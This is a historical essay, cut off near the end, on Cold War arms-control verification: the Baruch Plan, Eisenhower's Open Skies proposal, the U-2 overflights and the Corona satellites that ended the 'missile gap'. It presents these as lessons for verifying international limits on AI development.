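# Satellite reconnaissance and on-site inspection in Cold War arms control, and what AI agreements would need

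## What it takes to check an arms agreement

In 1961, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to limit their weapons or military activities, so that war becomes less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713. During the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to about 1990, the most important ones limited nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Each government had to find out whether the other was complying. Photographic satellites, from 1960, and foreign inspectors, from 1987, changed how well it could do so. Limits on AI development would raise the same problem, since a government would need to know what a rival was building in its data centers.

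Perry (1977) wrote in *The Faces of Verification* that states can do without checking an agreement when they trust one another, or when a violation would be so obvious or so harmless that nobody needs to look for it. Neither condition held between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence of what another state is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. For example, photographing fresh digging at a missile base by satellite is monitoring, while deciding whether the digging breaks a treaty is verification. In the United States, different offices do the two jobs. When a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the State Department supplies a verification assessment, and senators will probably also get a monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies, according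 to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes how compliance with a treaty is checked. The treaty's text sets out what each side may do, which tells analysts what to look for. Satellites, radars and inspectors gather data, and analysts sort it and compare sources, but some uncertainty usually remains. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation, and whether to complain, build weapons in response or leave the treaty. Woolf calls that decision essentially political, because treaty language can be vague and evidence is almost never complete. Two governments can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same photograph shows a violation.

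States monitor one another in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses without entering the other's territory. On-site inspection means visits, or a permanent presence, by foreign inspectors at agreed places. Woolf points out that a state would run its satellites even without a treaty, because they supply ordinary military intelligence. Inspectors can enter only if a treaty allows it. Both methods also collect information unrelated to the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Verification* notes that it is virtually impossible to design a monitoring device that does not pick up other information as well.

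People who argue about whether a treaty is "verifiable" often fail to separate what monitoring can detect, how soon it can detect it, and how much remaining doubt a government will tolerate.

Detection depends on the object as much as on the camera. Perry lists night, bad weather, equipment failure and gaps between observations as obstacles, and adds that some activities go unnoticed because they look ordinary. Satellites will detect a large construction site despite all of these obstacles, but they may miss a truck.

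Speed matters because evidence is useful only while there is time to act on it. If a rival needs three years to build a threatening force and responding takes two, the evidence has to arrive within the first year. Perry doubted that eventual discovery would deter much. New weapons take so long to build that a state caught partway through deploying one might have gained about as much as if it had finished in secret.

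Woolf says plainly that no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations that were politically damaging. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, told senators in 1988 that a new missile treaty offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence". The amount of doubt a government will accept also depends on its relations with the other side. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification measures in a treaty with Russia because he believed neither side had an interest in evading it.

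### Planning against a rival one cannot see

A hypothetical case shows why states are harmed when they cannot see each other's weapons. Two states, North and South, can each build 100 missiles in secret, but each would prefer that neither had any. Building 100 missiles costs 1 unit, and facing 100 missiles with none of one's own does 20 units of harm.

North does not know whether South has built its missiles, and puts the probability at *p*. If North builds, it loses 1 unit for certain. If it does not, it expects to lose 20 × *p*, so it is better off building whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5 percent. North cannot see into South, and a promise from South does little to lower *p*, because South would make the same promise whether or not it was arming. South faces the same choice, and each knows that the other is reasoning this way, which raises *p* further. So both build, although neither wanted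 the missiles or lied, and each ends up 1 unit worse off and no safer.

Suppose North now has a camera that would spot South's missiles nine times in ten, early enough for North to respond, and that never raises a false alarm. If North starts at *p* = 30 percent and sees nothing, the chance that South has armed anyway falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 percent, and North can safely hold off. With a camera that works eight times in ten, the chance would be about 8 percent, and North would still build. A modest difference in monitoring can therefore decide the outcome, and a state that fears greater harm needs a better camera.

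The case assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint. If South wants superiority, the camera only lets North find out sooner. But the mechanism is familiar. Vaynman observes that a state which wrongly expects restraint, and fails to match a threat, may lose more than it would have spent on arming. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), prepared for the State Department, was the first American study of international atomic control. It had already identified suspicion as a cause of secret arming in its own right, because a government that doubts its neighbor's good faith has a strong reason to start an illicit program.

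### An open society and a closed one

Around 1950 the United States knew less about Soviet weapons than the Soviet Union knew about American ones. Americans argued over their weapons in public, and Perry thought that, with few exceptions, the country could not carry out a large arms program without "great public clamor". The Soviet Union traditionally refused to release any military information and never published a detailed account of its military spending. In the later Cold War, *The Verification Issue*, an advocacy paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, still complained that Moscow could learn much of what it needed from American news media and congressional hearings, while Washington had no equivalent sources.

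Inspection therefore had more to offer the Americans, who could hardly get the same knowledge otherwise. The Soviet Union stood to gain only what the journalist John Newhouse, quoted by Perry, called "small benefits" from inspecting a country that concealed so little, and it stood to lose the secrecy that hid its weaknesses.

From 1946 to 1970, Perry writes, American negotiators insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and their Soviet counterparts usually replied that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage. The Soviet objection reflected a real military worry. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, by 1955 the United States had all the weapons it needed to attack the Soviet nuclear force, and mainly a lack of accurate targets held it back. Inspectors' notes, or photographs taken under the Open Skies overflights that President Eisenhower proposed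 that year, could have supplied those targets. Access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets useful to an enemy, and the weaker side had more to fear from that.

Still, the Soviet Union never rejected inspection entirely. In a tally of negotiating proposals that SIPRI cites, six Soviet proposals and twenty American ones included intrusive inspection. It is hard to say how many were sincere, since both governments sometimes made offers they expected the other to reject.

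### The 1946 proposals for atomic control

The first attempt to put a weapon under international control had already failed by then. Barnard and colleagues, a five-man board under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had tried to design an inspection system for atomic energy and concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. Work toward atomic power and work toward a bomb follow much the same course, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. Inspectors also could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. The board instead proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document is usually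 called, treats the opening of a mine by anyone else as a "red light" without further evidence, because that visible act would itself be a violation, whatever the mine was for.

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He had added "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and then discussing how to enforce the ban. He argued in committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. In the UN Security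 Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he attacked their plan as a bid for monopoly. A later Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared discussing control before disarmament to quarreling over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. SIPRI gives the American reply that it is prudent to find out whether the skin will keep before shooting the bear.

Inspection was only part of why the Baruch Plan failed, and better inspectors would probably not have saved it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved an offer of "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union held a veto. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.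 The United States would not surrender its own bombs without controls while it feared the Soviet army in Europe. The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals on December 31, 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### The weapons, and which of them show from above

In the decade after that test, both sides moved from bombs that only aircraft could deliver to bombs that missiles could carry. Later treaties focused on a few types of weapon, and overhead photographs reveal much more about some of these than others.

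| Weapon | What it is | What a camera overhead can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | A long-range aircraft carrying nuclear weapons | The aircraft on the ground, its airfield | Its true range, which refueling in flight extends |
| ICBM in a fixed launcher | An intercontinental ballistic missile, with a range above about 5,500 km, on a permanent pad or in a silo (an underground concrete shaft) | The construction work and the finished site | The missile's accuracy and number of warheads |
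| ICBM on a mobile launcher | A missile of the same range on a truck or rail car | Its bases, and any launcher in the open | How many launchers there are, and where they have gone |
| Intermediate-range missile | A land-based missile with a range of roughly 1,000 to 5,500 km, enough to reach Western Europe from the Soviet Union | Fixed sites easily, mobile launchers with difficulty | Whether added parts would let it fly farther |

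Silos are the easiest to check because they take a long time to dig, stay in place, and can be counted again a month later. Perry judged that American technical means could confirm the number of launchers, the number of the largest Soviet missiles and any new silo construction. But he called their ability to tell a multiple-warhead missile from a similar single-warhead one "nonexistent". Range was also hard to judge from outside, because engineers can rather easily turn a two-stage medium-range missile into a three-stage ICBM.

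Mobile missiles were the hardest to verify. Their parts are small enough to travel on ordinary roads and railways, so a photograph of ten launchers does not rule out another twenty in a forest. Perry thought that a total ban on mobile ICBMs might be credibly verifiable, but that a numerical limit probably was not. A photograph of a single launcher proves a violation of a ban, whereas an analyst who finds 60 launchers under a limit of 100 learns very little about whether the other side is complying.

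## Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and the U-2 flights, 1955–1960

On July 21, 1955, at a summit with the Soviet, British and French leaders in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed a plan that soon became known as Open Skies. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would also let the other photograph its territory from the air, take as many pictures as it wanted and study them at home.

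Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal put no limit on any weapon. He told the Geneva conference that the United States had found no inspection method that could ensure the elimination of nuclear weapons, and that many past disarmament proposals went further than inspectors could verify. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to start with inspection, learn how well it worked, and then reduce their weapons only as far as inspection could verify.

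### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of a fear of surprise attack. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of its spy planes, describes Eisenhower as determined to avoid another Pearl Harbor. A surprise nuclear attack could destroy cities as well as a fleet.

*Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) traces the plan to a meeting in June 1955 at the Quantico marine base in Virginia, where Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, had gathered a panel of experts. They believed the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. They therefore wanted a proposal that would test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If it was not, the United States could spend heavily to stay ahead. Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology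 suggested mutual inspection from the air. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had doubts until the evening before Eisenhower's speech, when he was won over by the plan's "drama and substance" at no apparent risk to the United States. Eisenhower's advisers agreed to keep the plan from the rest of their delegation, according to an editors' note in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*.

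### Khrushchev's objection

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, at first told Eisenhower that the proposal seemed to have merit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected it at a buffet early that evening. Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador to Moscow, recorded the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and only help each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, said that as a military man he agreed. Eisenhower replied that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Both Soviet leaders said that this was true in wartime, and Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure each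 side that the other was not about to attack.

Khrushchev had a point, because the two sides would not have gained equally. At breakfast with the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, the day before the speech, Eisenhower said the United States would lose nothing through mutual overflights, since the Russians already knew where its installations were. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955) records his example, the Smyth report. This official American account of the atomic bomb project had included a plan of the Hanford plutonium works, "a perfect bomber's map". The offer also left out American bases in allied countries, some of which were much closer to Soviet territory. Bulganin complained about this in a letter to Eisenhower in September.

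The flights would have harmed the Soviet Union by giving American bombers targets and exposing how few long-range bombers the Soviet air force had, a weakness it was hiding at the time. Pedlow and Welzenbach explain that at a 1955 air show, the same 10 Bison heavy bombers, then a new model, flew past several times, circling out of sight between passes, and Western observers reported more than 30.

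In August Bulganin gave a different reason for refusing. He told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, that both countries were so large that either could hide anything from aerial cameras. This is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's complaint about espionage, since useless photographs would make poor intelligence. But both men could have been partly right, because a photograph can show a bomber crew where an airfield is and still miss what is hidden elsewhere.

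The Soviet government was more consistent about when inspection should happen. In October 1955 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, showed some willingness to accept aerial photography, but only in the last stage of an agreement to reduce armaments and abolish atomic weapons. As in 1946, the Americans wanted inspection before disarmament and the Soviets wanted the reverse.

### Whether Eisenhower meant it

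Some historians regard the proposal as propaganda. In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, Marc Trachtenberg argues that the administration had little interest in offering terms the Soviets might accept, because its war plans depended on American superiority. He quotes Eisenhower as saying that the overflights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians", and he notes that American officials assumed the Soviets would refuse. He thinks Dulles treated arms control mainly as public relations. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an article from the period in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the aim as bringing "maximum moral pressure on the Russians".

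There is also evidence that Eisenhower would have gone through with Open Skies. He raised mutual overflights privately with Eden and added that he would just as soon let the Soviets watch American war games. By his own account, which Boulden quotes, he spent the rest of the summit trying to change Khrushchev's mind. In August 1955 his government proposed that each country fly its own aircraft with a host-country representative on board, and that observers on the ground check the blueprints. The Soviets had suggested the ground posts that May. In 1956 the Americans suggested a trial in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles containing no sensitive installations. Trachtenberg himself recommends a dissertation by Charles Appleby that takes the policy much more seriously than he does.

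Eisenhower could have meant the offer even if he expected the Soviets to refuse it. Acceptance would have given him photographs legally and at little cost that he would otherwise have to take in secret. While the plan was under consideration, he said he would give it "one shot" and that, if the Soviets refused, "we'll fly the U-2".

The claim that Open Skies would protect against surprise attack is weaker. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said he could mount a surprise attack on the Soviet Union no matter how many overflights there were. A photograph taken days earlier would show how many bombers were at a base, but would not reveal that they were about to take off. Observers stationed at the airfields might have given more protection. The flights were better suited to measuring an arms buildup over months or years.

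### Taking the pictures without permission

Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, in late 1954, and it was still in development when he spoke at Geneva. He gave the program to the CIA because he thought sending military aircraft over the Soviet Union would be too provocative. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, the pilots resigned from the Air Force Reserve and flew as civilians.

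The Air Force tried balloons first, launching 516 with cameras in early 1956 to drift across the Soviet Union and China, but only 34 obtained useful photographs. Soviet officials displayed captured balloons in Moscow, and Eisenhower ended the project.

The U-2 could fly at about 70,000 feet, higher than any Soviet fighter or anti-aircraft missile could reach in 1956. CIA officials also expected Soviet radar operators to have trouble following it, partly because of a 1952 study of radars left over from the Second World War. The first flight over Soviet territory left Wiesbaden in West Germany on July 4, 1956 and photographed the Leningrad shipyards, and the second passed over Moscow the next day. Soviet radar nevertheless detected both, though not over the two cities themselves. Film from the July flights showed tiny images of Soviet fighters climbing toward the U-2 and falling away. Moscow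 protested on July 10, and Eisenhower stopped the flights that evening. He told Allen Dulles, the CIA director, that if the Soviets did the same to the United States "the reaction would be drastic".

### The end of the bomber gap

Those first flights had already settled an argument in Washington about how many Bison bombers the Soviet Union had. The Air Force believed it had almost 100, and early in 1956 the Air Force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, had told senators that the Soviets had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s, its newest heavy bomber. Members of Congress and the press worried about a "bomber gap". The July flights photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them.

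The absence of heavy bombers at nine bases did not prove that there were none elsewhere. But a fleet of 100 would need large airfields, which are hard to hide from a camera, and the White House found the evidence strong enough to refuse the Air Force's request for more B-52s.

It could not explain the refusal in public. When the CIA began giving out lower figures in November 1956, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to hold down military spending. The agency also restricted access to the photographs so tightly that many of its own analysts never saw them. The U-2 had reassured the president and a small circle around him, but the public argument continued. The same problem returned when Americans began to fear a missile gap.

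### What the flights covered and missed

Pedlow and Welzenbach count 24 flights deep into Soviet territory between July 1956 and May 1960. The flights photographed about 1.3 million square miles, roughly 15 percent of the country. Eisenhower authorized each one himself, and they came in short bursts with long gaps between them. The flight of July 9, 1959 was the first in more than 16 months. Cloud could also spoil a mission. It covered most of Moscow when a U-2 flew over on July 5, 1956, and no U-2 returned to the capital.

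The U-2 flights photographed about 15 percent of the Soviet Union. The photographs were good enough for assessing bombers, which gather at known airfields. They were less useful for missiles, because a launch site might be anywhere in the other 85 percent. In early 1960 American officials were still giving the Senate different figures for the Soviet missile force.

The pictures also helped the United States plan for war. Before the flights, most of its information about Soviet targets dated from the Second World War or just after. Planners used the U-2 film to locate many targets precisely and identify new ones. This supports Khrushchev's objection at Geneva, since the flights that disproved the bomber gap also gave American crews targeting information.

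### The shootdown of May 1, 1960

After its first protest, the Soviet government had little reason to publicize the flights because, as the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* explains, doing so would have drawn attention to its inability to stop them. By 1960 it had a missile that could stop them, and in March Air Force experts warned the CIA that this missile had a high probability of hitting a U-2 at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough warning. The agency kept flying, partly because it hoped that more photographs would settle the dispute over Soviet missiles.

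Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan on May 1 to make the first U-2 flight across the whole Soviet Union, from south to north. Soviet radar operators picked him up before he crossed the border and could follow him easily because there was little other air traffic on the national holiday. Four and a half hours into the flight, a missile exploded just behind his aircraft near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. He parachuted down, and Soviet officials captured him.

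American officials assumed that the pilot was dead and announced that a weather research plane had strayed off course. Four years earlier, two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had recommended admitting the truth if the Soviets brought down a U-2, and saying that the flights were a guard against surprise attack, but nobody had followed up the suggestion. Khrushchev let the Americans repeat the weather story for several days, then revealed on May 7 that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. On May 11 Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight.

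The four powers were due to meet in Paris on May 16 to discuss subjects including Berlin and a possible ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev demanded an apology for the overflights. Eisenhower said they would not resume but refused to apologize, and the summit collapsed. Pedlow and Welzenbach nevertheless judge that the U-2 did U.S.-Soviet relations more good than harm, because without it Eisenhower could hardly have resisted demands for a much larger buildup. The CIA published that judgment about its own program, but Eisenhower's refusal to buy more B-52s lends it some support.

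### Why satellites were different

A U-2 over Sverdlovsk violated Soviet airspace, since states had long agreed that each controlled the airspace above its own territory. But in the 1950s no treaty specified how high that control reached. Satellites raised the question in a new form because they cannot steer around a country. A satellite orbits while the Earth turns beneath it, so in time it passes over many states, with or without their consent.

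The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. According to NASA, it had passed over the United States twice before Radio Moscow announced it. No government protested. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn" by establishing the freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite, NASA recounts. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, Quarles also told the cabinet that Sputnik might weaken later Soviet objections to satellites overhead.

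The argument came up at the failed Paris summit. Vernon Walters, who had traveled there with Eisenhower, described it in *General de Gaulle in Action* (1974), an article for a CIA journal. As Khrushchev denounced the U-2 flights, President Charles de Gaulle of France interrupted to say that a new Soviet satellite had crossed his country 18 times the day before without his permission, and asked how he could know that it carried no cameras.

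Sputnik set a precedent for satellites passing over other countries but did not settle the law. In the early 1960s, Soviet diplomats at the United Nations still argued that gathering intelligence from orbit was illegal. They dropped their demand for a ban in 1963, and by then the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declared space free for all states to use and barred them from claiming sovereignty there, but it did not mention spying or define where airspace ends.

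President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's entire territory. The treaty took effect in 2002. The United States withdrew in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left in December 2021.

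## How reconnaissance satellites ended the missile gap, 1957–1962

When the Soviet Union shot down Powers's U-2 in May 1960, American officials still did not know how many Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Since 1957 many of them had feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs large enough to make a surprise attack tempting. Some expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of launchers within a year or two, but CIA analysts later concluded that it had four launchers in mid-1960.

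### Sputnik, Khrushchev's claims and the number 500

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik. In November the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their agreed written judgment, with dissents in footnotes. They thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

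The evidence for 500 missiles was very thin. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to the bomber gap in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force intelligence officers had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, and calculated that this would take about 500 bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, the officers kept the number and applied it to missiles.

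In 1958 they supported it with a calculation. They measured the floor space of missile factories on U-2 photographs and worked out how many missiles an efficient plant of that size could make, assuming that output would rise as workers gained experience and that more plants would open once the first ones reached their peak. American officials then treated this estimate of what the Soviet Union could build as a forecast of what it would build.

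Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". In June of that year, two senior CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

Democrats had already taken up the issue. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned of a "missile-lag period" that would be most dangerous between 1960 and 1964. That same month another Democratic senator, Stuart Symington, took a former aide named Thomas Lanphier to see Allen Dulles at the CIA. The agency had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, and Lanphier insisted there had been many more. He worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM, so he had something to gain from a larger Soviet threat. An interagency committee checked and found no evidence for his claim.

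Lanphier had noticed a real inconsistency, though. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had made six could not deploy a hundred missiles within a year or two. He concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, but its count was right and the error was in its forecast of deployments.

The agencies accepted this slowly. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts advising the CIA found that the Soviets had made 25 tests, not the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace. In the next estimate, NIE 11-8-59, approved in February 1960, the agencies accepted that there was no crash program but still projected 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. They based the low figure on the output of one factory and the high figure on the output of two.

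Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap. He explained that the intelligence agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a Senate hearing a week later, said he would find out why the standard had changed. CIA director Allen Dulles faced hours of hostile questions. He could not tell the senators about the U-2 flights, and he had no photograph of a Soviet missile base to show them in any case.

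### The search for launch sites in 1960

After the hearing, Dulles ordered the agencies to pool their evidence. The Air Force had a long list of suspected ICBM sites and had not shared the evidence for it. A working group with members from the military services, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the suspected sites one at a time.

The group reported in April 1960 that the only operational ICBM site was Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan. NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an analyst who joined the group's successor, notes that this contradicted the estimate approved two months earlier. According to Bird and Bird, the group looked at about 95 places. Besides Tyuratam, it rated four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and it considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

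CIA analysts also asked American contractors what it took to build a missile base. Judging by the answers, a force of 500 ICBMs would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Activity on that scale should have left traces, but the analysts could find none.

The Air Force replied that nobody had looked in the right places, which was a reasonable objection at the time. In a July 1960 survey, later declassified (CIA, 1995), the CIA calculated that overhead photography since January 1959 had covered about 14 percent of the Soviet land suitable for ICBM sites and about 12 percent of the railroad network. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went further and claimed in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

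The agencies' August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs and the Air Force about 200. Each service had picked a number that suited its budget, since a large Soviet force justified more American bombers and missiles, and a small one left more money for ships and soldiers. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because their motive was obvious.

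### How Corona took its pictures and returned them

In February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona, a satellite program that the CIA and the Air Force ran together. In public the government called the satellites Discoverer and described them as scientific. It put four mice on one flight to support that story.

An earlier Air Force plan called for satellites that would radio their pictures to Earth. Corona's designers chose to return the film itself because they expected it to show more useful detail, but returning film made the project much harder.

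A Thor missile carried the satellite south from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, over open ocean, so that debris from a failed launch would not fall on a city. A second rocket, the Agena, pushed it into an orbit that passed close to both poles, so that each circuit crossed a different strip of ground. The camera pointed straight down, and its lens swept from side to side across the line of flight, taking a series of long, narrow pictures. The ground passed below at about five miles a second, so the camera had to compensate for the motion to keep the pictures from blurring. The exposed film wound onto a reel inside a capsule.

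The recovery began after about a day in orbit, as the satellite passed over a tracking station in Alaska. The Agena tilted downward by 60 degrees and released the capsule. Small thrusters spun the capsule to keep it steady, a rocket slowed it enough to fall out of orbit, and more thrusters then reduced the spin. The capsule shed its rocket and later its heat shield, and its parachute opened. Near Hawaii, an Air Force plane flew across the top of the parachute and caught it with a hook trailing from a kind of trapeze, and the crew winched the capsule in. A one-second error in releasing the capsule moved the landing point by about five miles.

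If the plane missed, the capsule would float so that a ship could recover it. It had a plug of compressed salt that dissolved in seawater after one to three days, letting the capsule sink before anyone else could pick it up.

### Twelve failures and the first success

All twelve of the program's missions between February 1959 and June 1960 failed. Eight carried cameras. Four of those never reached orbit, and on three others the camera or the film failed. The last one exposed all its film, but the rockets meant to spin the capsule malfunctioned and the film was lost. On a flight without a camera, a programming error brought the capsule down near the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen.

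Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, called it "a most heartbreaking business". When an airplane test flight goes wrong, the pilot can usually explain what happened, but Bissell's engineers had only telemetry, the performance data radioed to the ground. They had to guess at the fault, change something and launch again. They found that ordinary acetate film tore in the vacuum of space, and Eastman Kodak developed a polyester film that did not. They also replaced the spin rockets, which tended to explode, with jets of cold gas.

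On August 10, 1960, the United States launched a satellite with no camera, and a ship retrieved its capsule from the Pacific. The capsule was the first object anyone had recovered from orbit. The next satellite went up on August 18 with 20 pounds of film. A day later, Captain Harold Mitchell's aircrew caught its capsule in midair at about 8,500 feet, on their third pass.

The film covered about 1 million square miles of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites on it. The CIA history credits this mission with covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, but the agency's U-2 history gives a total of 1.3 million square miles for those flights. Even so, one mission had roughly matched four years of U-2 flights.

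The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's. The first camera had a nominal ground resolution of 40 feet, roughly the size of the smallest object it could distinguish. Analysts who studied the August film put the actual figure at 20 to 30 feet, which was enough to show a new rail spur or a large clearing in a forest. Later versions reached 10 feet by 1963 and 5 feet by 1967.

The August 1960 photographs supplied no direct evidence about ICBM bases, and the program remained unreliable. By August 1961 it had launched 17 satellites with cameras and recovered usable photographs from four. Those four covered about 13 million square miles, nearly half of the area that interested the United States.

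### From photographs to a count

The agencies had seen only some of this film when they issued their next full estimate in June 1961. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an annex to that estimate, gives the reasoning. Analysts had examined about 100 suspected areas without confirming a launch site in any of them, but they still estimated 50 to 100 operational launchers. They based that range largely on what they called their "sense of the tempo" of the Soviet program, together with an allowance for sites they had probably missed. They also listed Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural, in northern Russia, as working ICBM bases, although the Soviets had abandoned construction at Polyarnyy Ural in 1959.

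Satellites launched in June and July 1961 brought back the photographs that settled the matter. The first Soviet ICBM was so large that it could probably travel long distances only by rail, so analysts searched the photographs for missile bases along the railroads. They knew what a launch site looked like because the U-2 had photographed Tyuratam. Two of the launch areas there had massive pads that trains could reach directly. A newer one, which the analysts called Area C, had a pair of simpler pads, and trucks brought the missile over the last stretch by road.

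The satellite film showed the same paired pads, served by roads, at three places hundreds of miles from the test range. At the most advanced of them, Yur'ya, analysts counted eight launchers in four pairs, all still under construction. At a fourth place, near Kostroma, they saw only a new clearing large enough for one pair. They had not suspected Kostroma or one of the three confirmed sites, Yoshkar-Ola. This suggested that analysts could use satellite film to find bases nobody had thought to look for. Many areas they had suspected had no ICBM base.

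The match with Area C also helped them judge whether the new bases were ready to fire. Area C appeared to be designed for a smaller missile that the Soviets had begun testing in 1961, and about half of the tests of new vehicles that year had failed. The bases under construction therefore probably had no working missile yet.

On September 21, 1961, the agencies issued a revised estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, printed as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. For the low figure, they counted a few launchers at Tyuratam and one other base, perhaps Plesetsk. They set the high figure at 25 because the satellites might have missed a few working bases.

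| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59, approved February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | No agreed figure (Army and Navy about 50) | About 200 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | About 50 |
| Later CIA analysis | 4 | – |

Even the September range was too high, as the last row shows. Bird and Bird include the later count of 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The September forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125. For the high end, the analysts assumed that the Soviets had eight bases under construction and would start four more by the end of the year, each with eight launchers. Those 96 launchers plus the existing 25 gave roughly 125. The analysts could forecast two years ahead because a base took 18 months to two years to build and satellites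 could detect it early on.

### How much half a country can prove

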